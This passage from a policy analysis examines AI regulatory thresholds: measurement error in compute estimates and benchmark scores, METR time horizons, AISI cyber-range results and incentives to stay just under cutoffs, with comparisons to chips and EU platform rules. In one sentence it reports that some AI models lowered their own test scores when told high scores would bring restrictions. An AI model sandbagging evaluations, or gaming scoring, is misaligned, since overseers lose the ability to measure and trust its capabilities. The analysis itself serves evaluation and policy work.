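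AISI then built harder ranges with advice from the National Cyber Security Centre. The hardest, Zero Energy, has stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way to break in. On 1 December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that two OpenAI models had compromised it in every completed run. EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra completed all 12 of its runs and that an unrelated infrastructure fault stopped GPT-6 Astra's twelfth.

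| Reported | Model | Range | Full completions |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
| May 2026 | GPT-5.5 | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
| May 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 |
| May 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | Cooling Tower | 3 of 10 |
| December 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Zero Energy | None |
| December 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | Zero Energy | 11 of 11 completed runs |
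| December 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | 12 of 12 |

The conditions in the December test favoured the models. AISI had turned off their cyber safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models more initial access than AISI had intended. The results therefore don't show what a customer could do with the public versions, or how the models would fare against an alert security team. Still, AISI had expected the range to hold "for a lot longer" (Shanklin, 2026, *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*).

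Suppose the NSA had used The Last Ones range as its test and treated any model that finished it in at least half of its attempts as covered. The April version of Mythos Preview would have been below the cutoff and the May version above it. A developer that asked about the April version could have received an answer that was wrong for the May version, although both had the same name. By December, a cutoff on that range would probably have been so easy to meet that it could not distinguish the leading models.

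A cutoff on the Zero Energy range would have had a different problem, because GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded there and the two newer models always did. A cutoff at 10% would have sorted the three models the same way as one at 90%, so the choice of range mattered far more than the choice of number. GPT-5.6 Sol's failures also gave little warning of GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI rated Critical for cyber risk and had released by early September, less than six weeks after the order's deadline.

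Partial scores can give earlier warning. In April, Mythos Preview completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps in The Last Ones, and the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, completed 16, as The Decoder reported. Opus 4.6 had never finished, but its average showed that it was completing half the steps. Scores also depend on how much computation the testers allow. Performance was still improving at AISI's limit of 100 million tokens, so a cutoff needs a stated token budget as well as a score.

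AISI published all these success rates, which suggests that a government can report how models perform on a hacking test without revealing the tasks. The NSA could do the same.

Like the EU's cutoff, the NSA's should rise as models improve if it is meant to pick out the most capable models, but not if it is meant to mark a fixed level of danger, such as the ability to break into a well-protected network. The phrase "state-of-the-art" in the leaked definition suggests the first purpose, but the text of the order is compatible with either.

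## How measurement error moves systems between tiers

Measurement error could hardly have changed how a cutoff sorted the three models on the Zero Energy range, but results are often much closer. A committee or tester that measures the same system twice may get different numbers, and if the cutoff falls between them, the system's tier depends on which one counts.

Some measurement error is random and scatters results on both sides of the true value, so averaging more measurements reduces it. The rest is bias, which pushes every measurement in the same direction, and averaging doesn't remove it. Both affect how far a system must be from a cutoff before anyone can trust its tier, and that distance differs a lot between points, FLOP and test scores.

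### One point on the hospital score

On the Health Sector Coordinating Council's 15-point rubric, the tier changes between 4 and 5 points, between 8 and 9, and between 12 and 13. Of the 1,024 possible score sheets, 506 (49%) have one of those six totals, so a single point can move them to another tier. That number rises to 756 (74%) if the rubric's critical triggers mean that a 3 for patient safety always makes a tool Critical, because the tier then also depends on whether a committee gives a 2 or a 3 there.

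In the earlier example, the software that summarises patient records scored 9 points, including 2 for bias, which put it in the High tier. Another committee might give it 1 for bias because the vendor had tested it on several groups of patients. The total would then be 8, or Medium, and the hospital would no longer have to test a fallback procedure or send the vendor the full questionnaire. Neither committee would have made an obvious mistake, because the Council doesn't define a 1 or a 2.

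A simple model with invented error rates gives an idea of how often this might happen. In it, each of the five scores has a 10% chance of being one point higher than most committees would give and a 10% chance of being one point lower. A tool that deserves 9 points then drops to Medium, with 8 points or fewer, about 28% of the time, and two independent committees would put it in different tiers about 41% of the time. A tool that deserves 10 points drops to Medium only 6% of the time. A tool should therefore be at least two points from the nearest other tier, but Medium and High cover only four totals each, so no tool in them can be more than two points away.

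A hospital could measure its own error by having two committees score the same tools. The share of tools on which they agree is misleading by itself, because they would agree on some by luck. Cohen's kappa, a standard statistic, corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If two committees each rate 60% of tools Medium and 40% High, they would agree on 52% of tools by chance (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4). If they agree on 76%, kappa is 0.5, halfway between chance and perfect agreement.

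The Council's template also has a quick triage method, which may add to the disagreement because each result depends on several conditions at once. A tool with moderate financial risk is "likely Medium+" if people check all its output and it doesn't store patient data externally. A tool that handles patient data with limited human intervention is likely High. A tool that stores patient data externally but has all its output checked by people fits neither description, so each committee has to decide which condition matters more.

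Adding raters would reduce random disagreement but not a bias they share. On the Council's form, the person who wants the tool enters the initial risk level and justifies it in one or two sentences. Someone who is keen on a tool may underrate its risks without meaning to, and an equally keen colleague would probably do the same.

### Compute near the EU line

Under the European Commission's guidelines, a developer's compute estimate may be off by up to 30% of the reported figure. A developer whose model actually used between 0.7 and 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP can therefore report a number above or below the 10^25 threshold in good faith. The Commission can't tell which tier is correct from a reported figure between about 0.77 and 1.43 × 10^25. Epoch AI's estimates for Inflection-2, Pangu Ultra and one of Mistral's models all fall in that range.

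This margin matters little for the leading developers. Their training runs will cross the uncertain range in about five months if they grow fourfold a year. The margin matters more for a company that plans to train a model of about this size and needs to know whether the heavier duties will apply.

The choice of estimation method alone can account for the whole margin. To save memory, developers often discard intermediate results during training and calculate them again later. The Commission doesn't count this repeated work, but an estimate based on the operations the chips performed includes it, while an estimate based on the model's design does not. A developer that recalculates everything performs about eight operations per parameter per token instead of six. If the design-based estimate is 9 × 10^24 FLOP, the chips performed 1.2 × 10^25, and the developer has to subtract the repeated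 work.

Estimating compute from chip hours also requires knowing what share of their rated speed the chips achieved. In one worked example, the Commission considers an image generator trained for 200,000 hours on A100 chips. It assumes that the chips ran at 50% of a rated 3 × 10^14 operations per second and gets about 10^23 FLOP, its guideline for calling a model general-purpose. At 40%, the share that Jack Clark assumed in his cost estimates, the total would be 8.6 × 10^22 FLOP, below the guideline. Developers can look up the share for their own models, but outsiders usually have to guess.

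Outsiders' estimates generally have larger errors. When Epoch AI estimated training compute from benchmark scores, its average error was a factor of 2.2. With an error of that size, an estimate of exactly 10^25 could mean a true value anywhere from 4.5 × 10^24 to 2.2 × 10^25. The compute used in leading training runs would take about 14 months to grow from the bottom of that range to the top. Some errors will be larger than the average, so outside estimates can't settle a dispute about a model near the cutoff.

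The choice of what to count acts as a bias, shifting every estimate in the same direction. Heim and Koessler, for example, would leave out training after the main run. A model with 9 × 10^24 FLOP of main training and 14% more afterwards exceeds the threshold by the EU's count but not by theirs. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers, has driven gains in coding and maths since 2024, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), so later training may well take a larger share of compute now than it did then. The EU's count also has a gap, because it excludes the compute for training reward models, the separate models that some developers use to grade the main model's answers.

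### Sampling error in test scores

Testers can ask a model only some of the questions that a user might ask. If the model would give a dangerous answer to a share p of all such questions, and the testers ask n independent ones, the typical distance between the measured share and p is the standard error:

standard error = √(p(1 − p)/n)

xAI's former limit required dangerous answers to fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions. A model with a true rate of 4% meets that requirement. On a test of 200 questions, however, its standard error is 1.4 percentage points, and it will give ten or more dangerous answers, and so fail, about 28% of the time. A model with a true rate of 6% will pass about 23% of the time. For the test to be right 19 times out of 20, the true rate has to be below about 2.7% or above about 7.8%. With 2,000 questions, the 4% model would fail only about 1.5% of the time.

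The MASK benchmark's 1,000 questions are too few to settle a close result. Grok 4.1 scored 49% in one mode, below the limit of 50%, with a standard error of 1.6 points. A model that lies on half of all such questions would score 49% or less about 27% of the time.

The formula assumes that questions are independent, but often they aren't. A model that knows how to grow one virus will probably answer ten questions about it correctly. Two hundred questions in 20 groups of ten carry only as much information as 54 independent questions if the correlation between answers within a group is 0.3. METR's suite has about 230 tasks in about 80 families of similar tasks. To account for the similarity within families, METR calculates its margins of error by repeatedly drawing families at random, then tasks within them, then attempts at each task (METR, 2026, March post on modelling assumptions).

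Running a model on the same tasks again reduces measurement error less than adding new tasks does. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that, on tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If it succeeded half the time on that last third, running every task six times instead of once would cut the standard error by only about 15%. Using six times as many different tasks would cut it by 59%.

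### Errors that more questions can't fix

Suppose a model gives dangerous answers to 4% of plainly worded questions but to 8% when a determined user rewords them. Safety depends on the second figure, which is above xAI's old limit. Testers who ask only the plain versions will wrongly pass the model 72% of the time with 200 questions, and lengthening the test to 2,000 questions raises that to about 98.5%.

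Weak elicitation can move a system between tiers, and its effect on a score can be far larger than sampling error. Grok 4 Fast had a dishonesty rate of 47% on MASK with reasoning and 63% without it, a gap about ten times the standard error of either score. In Anthropic's code-speedup test, the choice of tools alone would have determined whether Claude Opus 4.6 fell above or below a 300-fold cutoff.

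The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) recommends that testers match the effort of a realistic attacker, who may have better tools a few months after release. It suggests leaving room for such improvements or treating a result as valid for only a limited time. Leaked test questions can cause the opposite error, false inclusion, because a model trained on them may score well without having the ability being tested.

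METR first chooses tools and fixes obvious problems on a small set of tasks, then runs the model on a separate, larger set. People check whether the model gamed the scoring in suspicious runs, and METR also checks whether the model had enough tokens. These steps reduce bias, but testers can't know how much better somebody else might do with the same model.

### Measuring the strongest models

METR's time horizon is a useful case because METR and outside researchers have studied its errors in detail. It is the length of task, in the time that a skilled human would need, at which a model succeeds half the time. METR records which tasks a model completes and fits a curve to the results:

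chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the length of the task, h is the time horizon, and β sets how steeply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, that chance is one half.

*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports that Opus 4.6 had an estimated time horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, explains that the interval is so wide because the model was close to the limit of what the test could measure. None of the tasks took longer than 30 hours, and few came close, so METR had little evidence about where the model would start to fail. In May 2026, METR began warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with those tasks.

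According to Newsroom America, METR's original plot showed time horizons doubling every four months. At that pace, the interval for Opus 4.6 covers about 15 months of progress. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues at METR, 2026) reported results that included tasks estimated to take people far longer than the old ones. The update also added open-ended tasks that a computer can't score. In one, METR's researchers judged evaluations that models had designed and found none of them useful, Newsroom America reports. Such tasks may be closer to real research, but their scores depend on human judges, which brings back the kind of disagreement that affects the hospital rubric.

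METR's curve fitting can also lower a model's estimated horizon when the model does better on easy tasks. Opus 4.6 occasionally failed very short tasks. When METR changed the data so that the model succeeded on every task under 15 minutes, its estimated horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. The occasional failures had made the curve shallower, so it fell to 50% at a longer task length. With a cutoff at 10 hours, doing better on the easy tasks and the same on all others would have put the model in the more lenient tier.

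Several other choices matter about as much. METR measures how long tasks take humans using only successful attempts. In the LessWrong post *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) found that including failed attempts makes the tasks look longer.

| Source of error | Effect on the 50% time horizon |
|---|---|
| Which tasks are in the suite | Often a factor of two either way |
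| Other reasonable curves | Up to 35% lower for recent models |
| Leaving out public tasks | 40% lower for Opus 4.6; usually within 5–10% for other models |
| Errors in task lengths | Perhaps 30% lower for leading models; anywhere from 0 to 60% |
| A fitting mistake that METR corrected in March 2026 | Up to 20% lower for recent models |
| Including failed human attempts | 28–47% higher |

More runs wouldn't have fixed any of these. The task lengths are a particular problem. METR estimates that 80% of individual human times fall within a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of expert guesses within a factor of four. METR has therefore probably overestimated the lengths of the tasks with the longest recorded times, which inflates the scores of the best models. ErnestScribbler's correction points in the opposite direction, so it is unclear whether the overall bias is upward or downward.

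Changing the test also changes the results. When METR (2026) introduced a larger set of tasks and new testing software in January, its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55% and its estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell by 57%, although the models had not changed. A law that set a cutoff in hours would therefore have to specify the version of the test.

Equal proportional increases in time horizon also don't represent equal gains in ability. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 26 AIs on 228 tasks and found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for the AIs. A small improvement can therefore raise a model's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30, while the same tenfold increase from 30 minutes to 5 hours takes a much larger improvement. A cutoff at 10 minutes would therefore put models with nearly the same ability in different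 tiers.

The trend is much more robust than the individual scores. In ErnestScribbler's analysis, doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation, because an error that affects all models alike cancels out of their rate of improvement. That error remains when a regulator compares one model's score with a fixed number of hours.

### Moving the line to allow for error

The simplest remedy is a guard band, such as the gap Anthropic left between uplifts of 2.8 and 5. A tester worried about a true rate of 5% might require a measured rate below 3%. Another option is to base the decision on a confidence bound, the highest or lowest true rate reasonably consistent with the result. A cautious regulator would allow a model into the lenient tier only if the upper bound was below 5%. A regulator who wanted firm evidence before imposing duties would put a model in the strict tier only if the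 lower bound was above 5%.

This example applies the rules to a test of 200 independent questions, using one-sided 95% bounds. The model with a true rate of 4% belongs in the lenient tier, and the one with 6% belongs in the strict tier.

| Rule for the lenient tier | 4% model wrongly in strict tier | 6% model wrongly in lenient tier |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 10 dangerous answers (measured rate below 5%) | 28% | 23% |
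| Fewer than 6 (guard band, measured rate below 3%) | 81% | 2% |
| Fewer than 5 (upper bound below 5%) | 90% | 0.6% |
| Fewer than 16 (lower bound not above 5%) | 0.7% | 85% |

None of these changes makes the test more informative, so each reduces one kind of error by increasing the other. If the two errors are equally bad and the two models are equally common, the plain 5% rule does the least harm. If missing a dangerous model is 19 times as bad as the other error, both cautious rules do much better than the plain one. Putting every model in the strict tier without testing does slightly better still, because models this close to the line are too similar for 200 questions to separate usefully.

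Retesting with 200 new questions adds information, but the effect depends on how the tester combines the results. Pooling all 400 answers lowers the chance of misclassification to about 18% for the 4% model and 17% for the 6% model. If a model must pass both tests, the 4% model fails 48% of the time and the 6% model passes only about 5% of the time. If one pass is enough, the 4% model fails 8% of the time and the 6% model passes 41% of the time. A developer that can retest until it passes is in effect using the one-pass rule.

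The same trade-off appears with the other proxies. Suppose two hospital committees score each tool independently and the higher total counts. The chance that a tool that should score 9 points ends up in Medium falls from 28% to 8%, but the chance that a tool that should score 8 ends up in High rises from 28% to 49%. To be sure of catching every model above 10^25 FLOP despite a 30% error, the Commission would have to act on any report above 7.7 × 10^24, which could bring in models that actually used only 5.4 × 10^24.

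When the interval is very wide, a model's tier depends largely on which bound is compared with the cutoff. If the developer had to show that Opus 4.6's time horizon was below the cutoff, the model would be in the strict tier at any cutoff up to 66 hours. If a regulator had to show that the time horizon was above the cutoff, the model would be in the lenient tier at any cutoff over 5.3 hours.

The Frontier Model Forum suggests that developers can reduce testing by concentrating on close cases. A developer may begin with part of a benchmark and run the rest only if the first results come near a level of concern. Far from the threshold, even a large measurement error wouldn't change the conclusion. The Forum adds that developers may choose to err toward further testing, since missing a harmful capability is worse than running extra tests. That reasoning is weaker when the stricter tier means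 holding back a release.

*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) proposes using Bayesian networks to set quantitative thresholds that account for uncertainty. These networks are diagrams of linked causes with a probability attached to each link. Testers could use them to combine benchmark results with evidence about attackers and defences, and update the estimated risk as evidence came in. A regulator could then compare that probability directly with the cost-of-error rule, A / (A + B), without first turning it into a pass mark. The paper illustrates the method with phishing but doesn't propose a definitive threshold.

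Such a network would make the uncertainty visible, but its probabilities would still come partly from benchmarks, with whatever bias those have. A guard band based on the standard error does not correct for that bias either. If better tools could double a model's score within a few months, a tester concerned about a score of 60% would need a working cutoff near 30%, even if the test had a million questions and almost no standard error.

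## Incentives to stay just under a cutoff

Measurement error puts some systems on the wrong side of a cutoff by accident, but developers can also keep a system under the cutoff deliberately. The more burdensome the stricter tier's requirements are, the more developers gain by avoiding them.

Suppose, with invented figures, that crossing 10^25 FLOP costs a developer $5 million in compliance, and that every 10^24 FLOP it cuts from a planned training run costs it $1.5 million in profit. A developer planning to use 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP would stay just under the cutoff, because it would lose $3 million in profit but save $5 million in compliance. If it were planning to use 2 × 10^25 FLOP, staying under would lose it $15 million, so it would cross the cutoff and comply. The break-even point is about 1.33 × 10^25 FLOP. If every developer reasoned this way, all the models planned for the range between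 10^25 and 1.33 × 10^25 FLOP would end up just below the cutoff, leaving that range empty.

Economists call a jump in obligations at a cutoff a notch. A sign of avoidance is bunching, an excess of cases just below the cutoff, usually with a shortage just above it.

A developer can stay under a compute cutoff by training a smaller model, which probably lowers the risk somewhat, or by leaving part of the compute out of its count, which doesn't. The difference matters for safety, but we can't tell from bunching alone which one happened.

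### French firms with 49 employees

Some of the clearest evidence of firms bunching just below a cutoff comes from French labour law. A firm with 50 or more workers must create a works council, set up a health and safety committee, appoint a union representative and report detailed information on its staff to the Labour Ministry. In *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution*, Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen (2016) studied French firms between 1995 and 2007 and found unusually many just below 50 workers and unusually few just above it. US firms show no such bunching below 50.

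Their model explains how a modest cost can produce a wide gap. A manager of ability α who employs n workers at wage w produces αf(n), and the firm's profit is:

αf(n) − wn, with up to 49 workers

αf(n) − τwn − F, with 50 or more

τ is the factor by which the duties raise the cost of each worker, and F is a fixed cost. A firm stays at 49 workers if the first expression, at n = 49, is larger than the highest value it can reach under the second.

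In one example, the duties that begin at 50 workers add 1% to the cost of each worker, plus a fixed cost of 7% of one worker's wage, and as a result no firm employs between 50 and 59 workers. A firm that would otherwise have employed 60 people gives up only about 1% of its profit by stopping at 49, because a firm near its best size loses very little by being slightly smaller. Slightly shrinking a training run probably also loses a developer little. If the first cuts to a planned run cost less than later ones, a $5 million notch would affect larger planned models than the simple example suggests.

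From the real data, Garicano and colleagues estimate that the French duties cost firms the same amount as a 2.3% tax on labour would. The valley just above the cutoff isn't completely empty, which they attribute to measurement error and the time firms take to adjust. They estimate the total loss at 3.4% of GDP, or 1.3% if wages could fall freely. Those totals depend heavily on the model, but the bulge just below the cutoff is visible in a simple count of firms.

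### Chips designed to fit export limits

US limits on chip exports to China are closer to AI tiering, because they use a chip's technical specifications as a proxy for what a buyer could do with it. The October 2022 rules restricted a chip only if it reached two thresholds. The first was a processing performance of 4,800, calculated by multiplying the chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in the numbers it works on. Nvidia's A100 scores 4,992, because it performs 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second. The second threshold was a rate of 600 gigabytes per second for exchanging data with other chips.

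Nvidia responded by lowering the data rate. Its A800, made for Chinese customers, exchanged data at 400 gigabytes per second instead of the A100's 600, according to a Reuters story in The Express Tribune. The company said the chip "meets the US Government's clear test for reduced export control". It then made the H800, a version of its newer H100 with about half the data rate, Data Center Dynamics reported. Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent used the H800.

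Designing chips to fall just under the limit was legal, and a published limit gives companies a reason to do so. But the Commerce Department came to believe that such chips could "provide nearly comparable AI model training capability", according to CSET, a think tank at Georgetown University. The limit, which was a proxy for that capability, no longer separated out the chips that worried officials.

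In October 2023, the Bureau of Industry and Security announced that it was dropping the data rate and adding a limit on performance density, meaning processing performance divided by the chip's area in square millimetres (*Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment*, 2023). A data-centre chip now needed a regular licence if its performance was at least 4,800, or if its performance was at least 1,600 and its density at least 5.92.

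For example, a chip with a performance of 4,000 and an area of 600 square millimetres has a density of 6.7 and needs a licence. Spreading the same performance over 800 square millimetres lowers the density to 5, but the designer must pay for a third more silicon. Officials told reporters that the new limit would cover the A800 and H800, according to Export Compliance Daily. The limit was also meant to stop buyers from combining many smaller chips to match a restricted one.

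Nvidia soon designed a chip to fit the new rules as well. Only the 4,800 limit applied to gaming chips, and the RTX 4090 exceeded it by 10%, according to Jon Peddie Research. Nvidia then released the RTX 4090 D for China with 11% fewer processing cores (14,592 instead of 16,384). If performance fell in proportion, the new chip was about 2% under the limit.

Under the new metric, Nvidia still built chips to fit just under the cutoff, but it had to reduce processing power, which was closer to what officials cared about than the connection speed it had reduced for the A800. The RTX 4090 D had about a tenth less processing power.

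### Platforms near 45 million users

The EU's Digital Services Act puts an online platform in a stricter tier once it averages 45 million monthly users in the EU. Platforms publish their own counts every six months, so a platform might be able to get below the cutoff by counting differently.

Telegram is the best-known company suspected of keeping its reported user count under a cutoff. In February 2024, it reported 41 million users, 9% below the 45 million cutoff, and argued that the relevant number was even lower because only some of its functions counted as an online platform (Euronews, 2024). In August it gave no new figure and said only that it had "significantly fewer than 45 million" users. Mezha.Media (2024) reported that the European Commission's research centre was investigating the true number, and that officials considered the missing figure a breach in itself.

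The suspicion that Telegram was understating its size remained unproven. In February 2025, the Belgian regulator that supervises Telegram thought the service was unlikely to exceed 45 million users, according to Euronews (2025). Commission Executive Vice-President Virkkunen (2025) confirmed that month that the Commission had not placed Telegram in the stricter tier. A reported count of 41 million is consistent with either underreporting or an accurate count.

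The pornography site XVideos reported 150 million EU users in 2023, 84 million in August 2024 and 31 million in February 2025, according to Heise's *Digital Services Act*. The European Commission had put the site in the stricter tier in December 2023. XVideos' operator said the figures fell because it had found a way to remove repeat visits from the count. It said almost 40% of its EU users browse in private mode, which makes one person look like a new visitor each time.

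This is arithmetically possible, because a site with 31 million users would get 84 million if it counted 60% of them once and the other 40% about five times each. The same operator's other site, XNXX, also reported a fall, from 77 million to 46 million, but remained just above the cutoff. An operator choosing numbers only to escape the duties would presumably have reported a slightly lower one.

Other platforms have also reported figures just above the line. WhatsApp's broadcasting feature averaged about 46.8 million users in late 2024, according to Morrison Foerster's *Social Links*. *ChatGPT faces EU risk rules after declaring 159.1 million users* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Roblox declared 46.6 million in 2026. A proper test for bunching would need the counts of every platform near the line, including those that never made the news.

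The law also leaves room for honest disagreement about how many users a service has. Garot's *On the importance of "average monthly active recipients" (AMAR)* explains that the Commission has guidelines but no binding method for counting them. A visit may have to last from 3 to 45 seconds to count, depending on the service. In August, Brandstätter's *EU platform user-counting rules create legal uncertainty beyond Big Tech* (2026) warned that the unclear method could decide whether smaller services exceed the cutoff.

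### Adjusting a risk score

Engineers face a similar temptation with risk priority numbers, the products of the three 1-to-10 ratings in failure mode and effects analysis. Suppose a company requires corrective action at 100 or more. A failure rated 7 for severity, 4 for frequency and 4 for difficulty of detection scores 112. If the team persuades itself that detection deserves a 3, the score falls to 84 and the company no longer requires corrective action.

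The Automotive Industry Action Group, a US trade body, advised against such cutoffs in the 2008 edition of its manual, warning that they could lead teams to spend their time justifying lower ratings. In 2019, the group and its German counterpart stopped multiplying the three ratings together. Their joint handbook instead uses a table that assigns a high, medium or low priority for action based on all three ratings, with the most weight on severity. The industry's warning is a judgment based on decades of using the method, not on a count of adjusted scores.

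### What is known about AI developers

The same incentives exist in AI, but they are weak for the largest developers. A company training a model with 30 times the compute at the cutoff would have to cut most of that compute to avoid the duties. A company whose planned model is slightly above the cutoff has more reason to scale it down, and a cluster of models just below 10^25 or 10^26 FLOP would suggest that such companies are doing so.

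Public data can't show whether developers keep models just under a cutoff. Kumar and Manning cite estimates from April 2025 of about 30 public models above 10^25 FLOP, including two above 10^26, which leaves about 28 between those two levels. They also found that each tenfold range of model size has tended to receive about ten times as much of the total compute as the range below it, which implies roughly equal numbers of models in each range. If that pattern holds, about three models would fall within 30% of 10^25 FLOP on each side.

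If avoidance doubled the number of models just below the cutoff from three to six, that would still be weak evidence of avoidance, because chance alone would produce six or more about one time in ten. Outside estimates of compute are also too rough to show which models fall in such a narrow band. At 10^26 FLOP, only two models were above the cutoff, which is far too few to test for a gap.

The estimates near 10^25 mentioned earlier, for Inflection-2, Pangu Ultra and one of Mistral's models, don't suggest that developers were avoiding the cutoff, because none is clearly below it. But all three models came out before the EU duties began to apply in August 2025, and developers may have become more careful since. Kumar and Manning acknowledge that the rules could make companies less willing to release models above the cutoffs, in which case their forecasts would be too high.

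Developers who choose round budgets could bunch clearly just below the cutoffs even if they weren't trying to avoid them. On Jack Clark's cost estimates, $10 million buys about 9.6 × 10^24 FLOP, just under the 10^25 cutoff, and $100 million buys about 9.6 × 10^25, just under the 10^26 cutoff.

More efficient training methods could also move models below a cutoff. Harned, in *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute*, describes a model design that avoids matrix multiplication, the most demanding part of the calculation, and cuts memory use during training by up to a factor of ten. Researchers had tested it only on models of up to about 3 billion parameters. Other researchers combined six openly available models, and the combination beat GPT-4o on a test of instruction following. People would want such improvements even without regulation.

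Harned also describes a more deliberate way to stay under the cutoff. A company could train a large model with more than 10^25 FLOP, keep it out of the EU, and use it to train a smaller model that is nearly as capable. It could then sell the smaller model in the EU with a training total below the cutoff. Companies already train small models this way because they are cheaper to run, so the practice alone wouldn't reveal a company's motive.

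A planning document would be much better evidence than a chart that a developer stayed under a cutoff on purpose. If a developer capped its compute budget at 9.9 × 10^24 FLOP and wrote that the AI Act was the reason, that would be proof for that developer. Nvidia had a commercial reason to say that its chips met the export test, because customers needed to know they could buy them. An AI developer has little to gain from announcing that it stayed under a cutoff. The EU's AI Office is better placed than outside researchers to find out, because it can demand information from developers.

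The same pressure can affect test scores. Grok 4.1's dishonesty rate was just under xAI's limit, but this is weak evidence of bunching because xAI also released models that were well over the limit. AI models may also respond to the incentive, since some have lowered their own test scores in experiments when told that high scores would lead to restrictions.

### Hospital sponsors who score their own tools

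A score of 9 on the Health Sector Coordinating Council's rubric brings the duties of the High tier, so a tool's sponsor, the staff member who wants it, has a reason to prefer an 8. This incentive isn't evidence that sponsors score low, and some may score high out of caution.

A hospital could check by having someone with no stake in the purchase score the same tools without seeing the sponsor's answers. If the sponsor's totals were lower on average, that would suggest bias. If the difference was greatest for tools the independent scorer put at 9 or 10, the cutoff would be a likely cause.

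Simply counting the tools that score 8 would be misleading. There are 155 possible score sheets that total 8 points and 135 that total 9, so 8s could outnumber 9s even if all the scoring were honest. A sponsor might also have lowered a tool's score by making it safer. If a hospital adds a clinician to check every output, the autonomy score should fall, and encouraging that change is one of the better effects a cutoff can have.

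### How well the defences work

Anti-avoidance clauses are meant to stop specific tricks. Under the chip rules, a manufacturer can't escape the limits by putting several weaker chips on one circuit board, because the rules count the board's total performance. The 2023 update also covers foreign subsidiaries of companies based in China. In the EU, the one-third rule for modified models has a related purpose, though it leaves the gap described earlier. Such clauses work best when regulators can anticipate the trick, which they couldn't do with the A800.

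Regulators have to deal with changes that companies make just before a decision. The EU's Digital Markets Act puts services in a stricter tier partly by their number of business users. In late July 2023, Meta limited how many advertisements each person could post on Marketplace, which removed the criterion for identifying business users, according to Agence Europe. The Commission put Marketplace in the stricter tier that September, relying on data from the previous three years.

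In June 2026, the EU's General Court annulled that decision, as SCL's *General Court annuls decision designating Meta as a gatekeeper for Marketplace* (2026) reports. The court faulted the Commission for not analysing the effects of the July changes. A regulator may still be able to act against a late change, but it has to explain why the change makes no difference instead of relying only on the old numbers.

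Independent measurement makes it harder to get under a cutoff by miscounting. When Pornhub reported fewer than 45 million users, the European Commission judged the figure unreliable and turned to the web-traffic company Similarweb, according to Biometric Update's *Adult content sites maneuver to escape VLOP designation under EU’s DSA*. Similarweb puts Pornhub's EU audience at around 75 million. Pornhub replied that an outside estimate should face the same scrutiny as its own.

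The complaint has some merit. The Commission also relied on outside data to classify another site, Stripchat, but removed it from the tier after Similarweb revised its figures to well below the line. Baldari (2026), in *Il Tribunale UE conferma*, reports that the General Court nevertheless rejected a challenge by Stripchat's owner in October 2026. Independent measurement removes the incentive to understate a number, but the measurement can still be wrong. It also doesn't address products that have been redesigned to fit under a cutoff, since anyone who measured the A800 would have got 400 gigabytes per second.

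A power to designate systems below the cutoff, such as the Commission has under the AI Act, weakens the incentive to stay under it. In the example at the start of this section, suppose a developer just under 10^25 FLOP had a 40% chance of designation. Its expected saving would fall from $5 million to $3 million, and only developers planning models of up to 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP would still benefit from cutting back. The effect depends on developers believing that the regulator will notice them. Keeping a test secret also makes it harder to aim just below a cutoff, but it leaves honest developers unsure which side of the cutoff they are on.

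The chip rules help officials spot products near the limits. Before exporting some chips that fall just below the limits to China, companies must notify officials, who then have 25 days to decide whether the sale needs a licence. For AI models, a short notice for every training run above, say, half the cutoff would serve the same purpose with little effort.

Combining several measures makes a rule easier to avoid if a system must exceed every limit to be covered, and harder to avoid if exceeding any one is enough. The 2022 chip rules applied only to chips that reached both limits, so Nvidia could avoid them by lowering whichever number was easier to lower. The 2023 rules apply to data-centre chips that fail either of two tests, so a designer has to pass both. SB 1047 had the same weakness as the 2022 rules because it required a model to exceed both a compute line and a cost line, and a developer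 could have avoided it by staying under just one. A rule that covered any model above 10^25 FLOP or above a set score on a capability test would be harder to avoid.

A rule of this kind also catches more harmless systems. CSET found that the 2023 chip rules covered many more products, including powerful gaming chips and weaker data-centre chips that nobody needs for training the most advanced models. To limit this, the government treated chips more leniently if companies neither designed nor marketed them for data centres. That gave manufacturers a new limit to stay within, which depends partly on how they describe their products.

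## Graded obligations and other alternatives

When fewer duties depend on a cutoff, developers have less reason to avoid it, and it does less damage if it is wrong. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill on the most advanced AI models, keeps the 10^26 cutoff but attaches only light duties to it. Heavier duties begin at two other cutoffs, which are based on a developer's size.

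### Three tiers of developer

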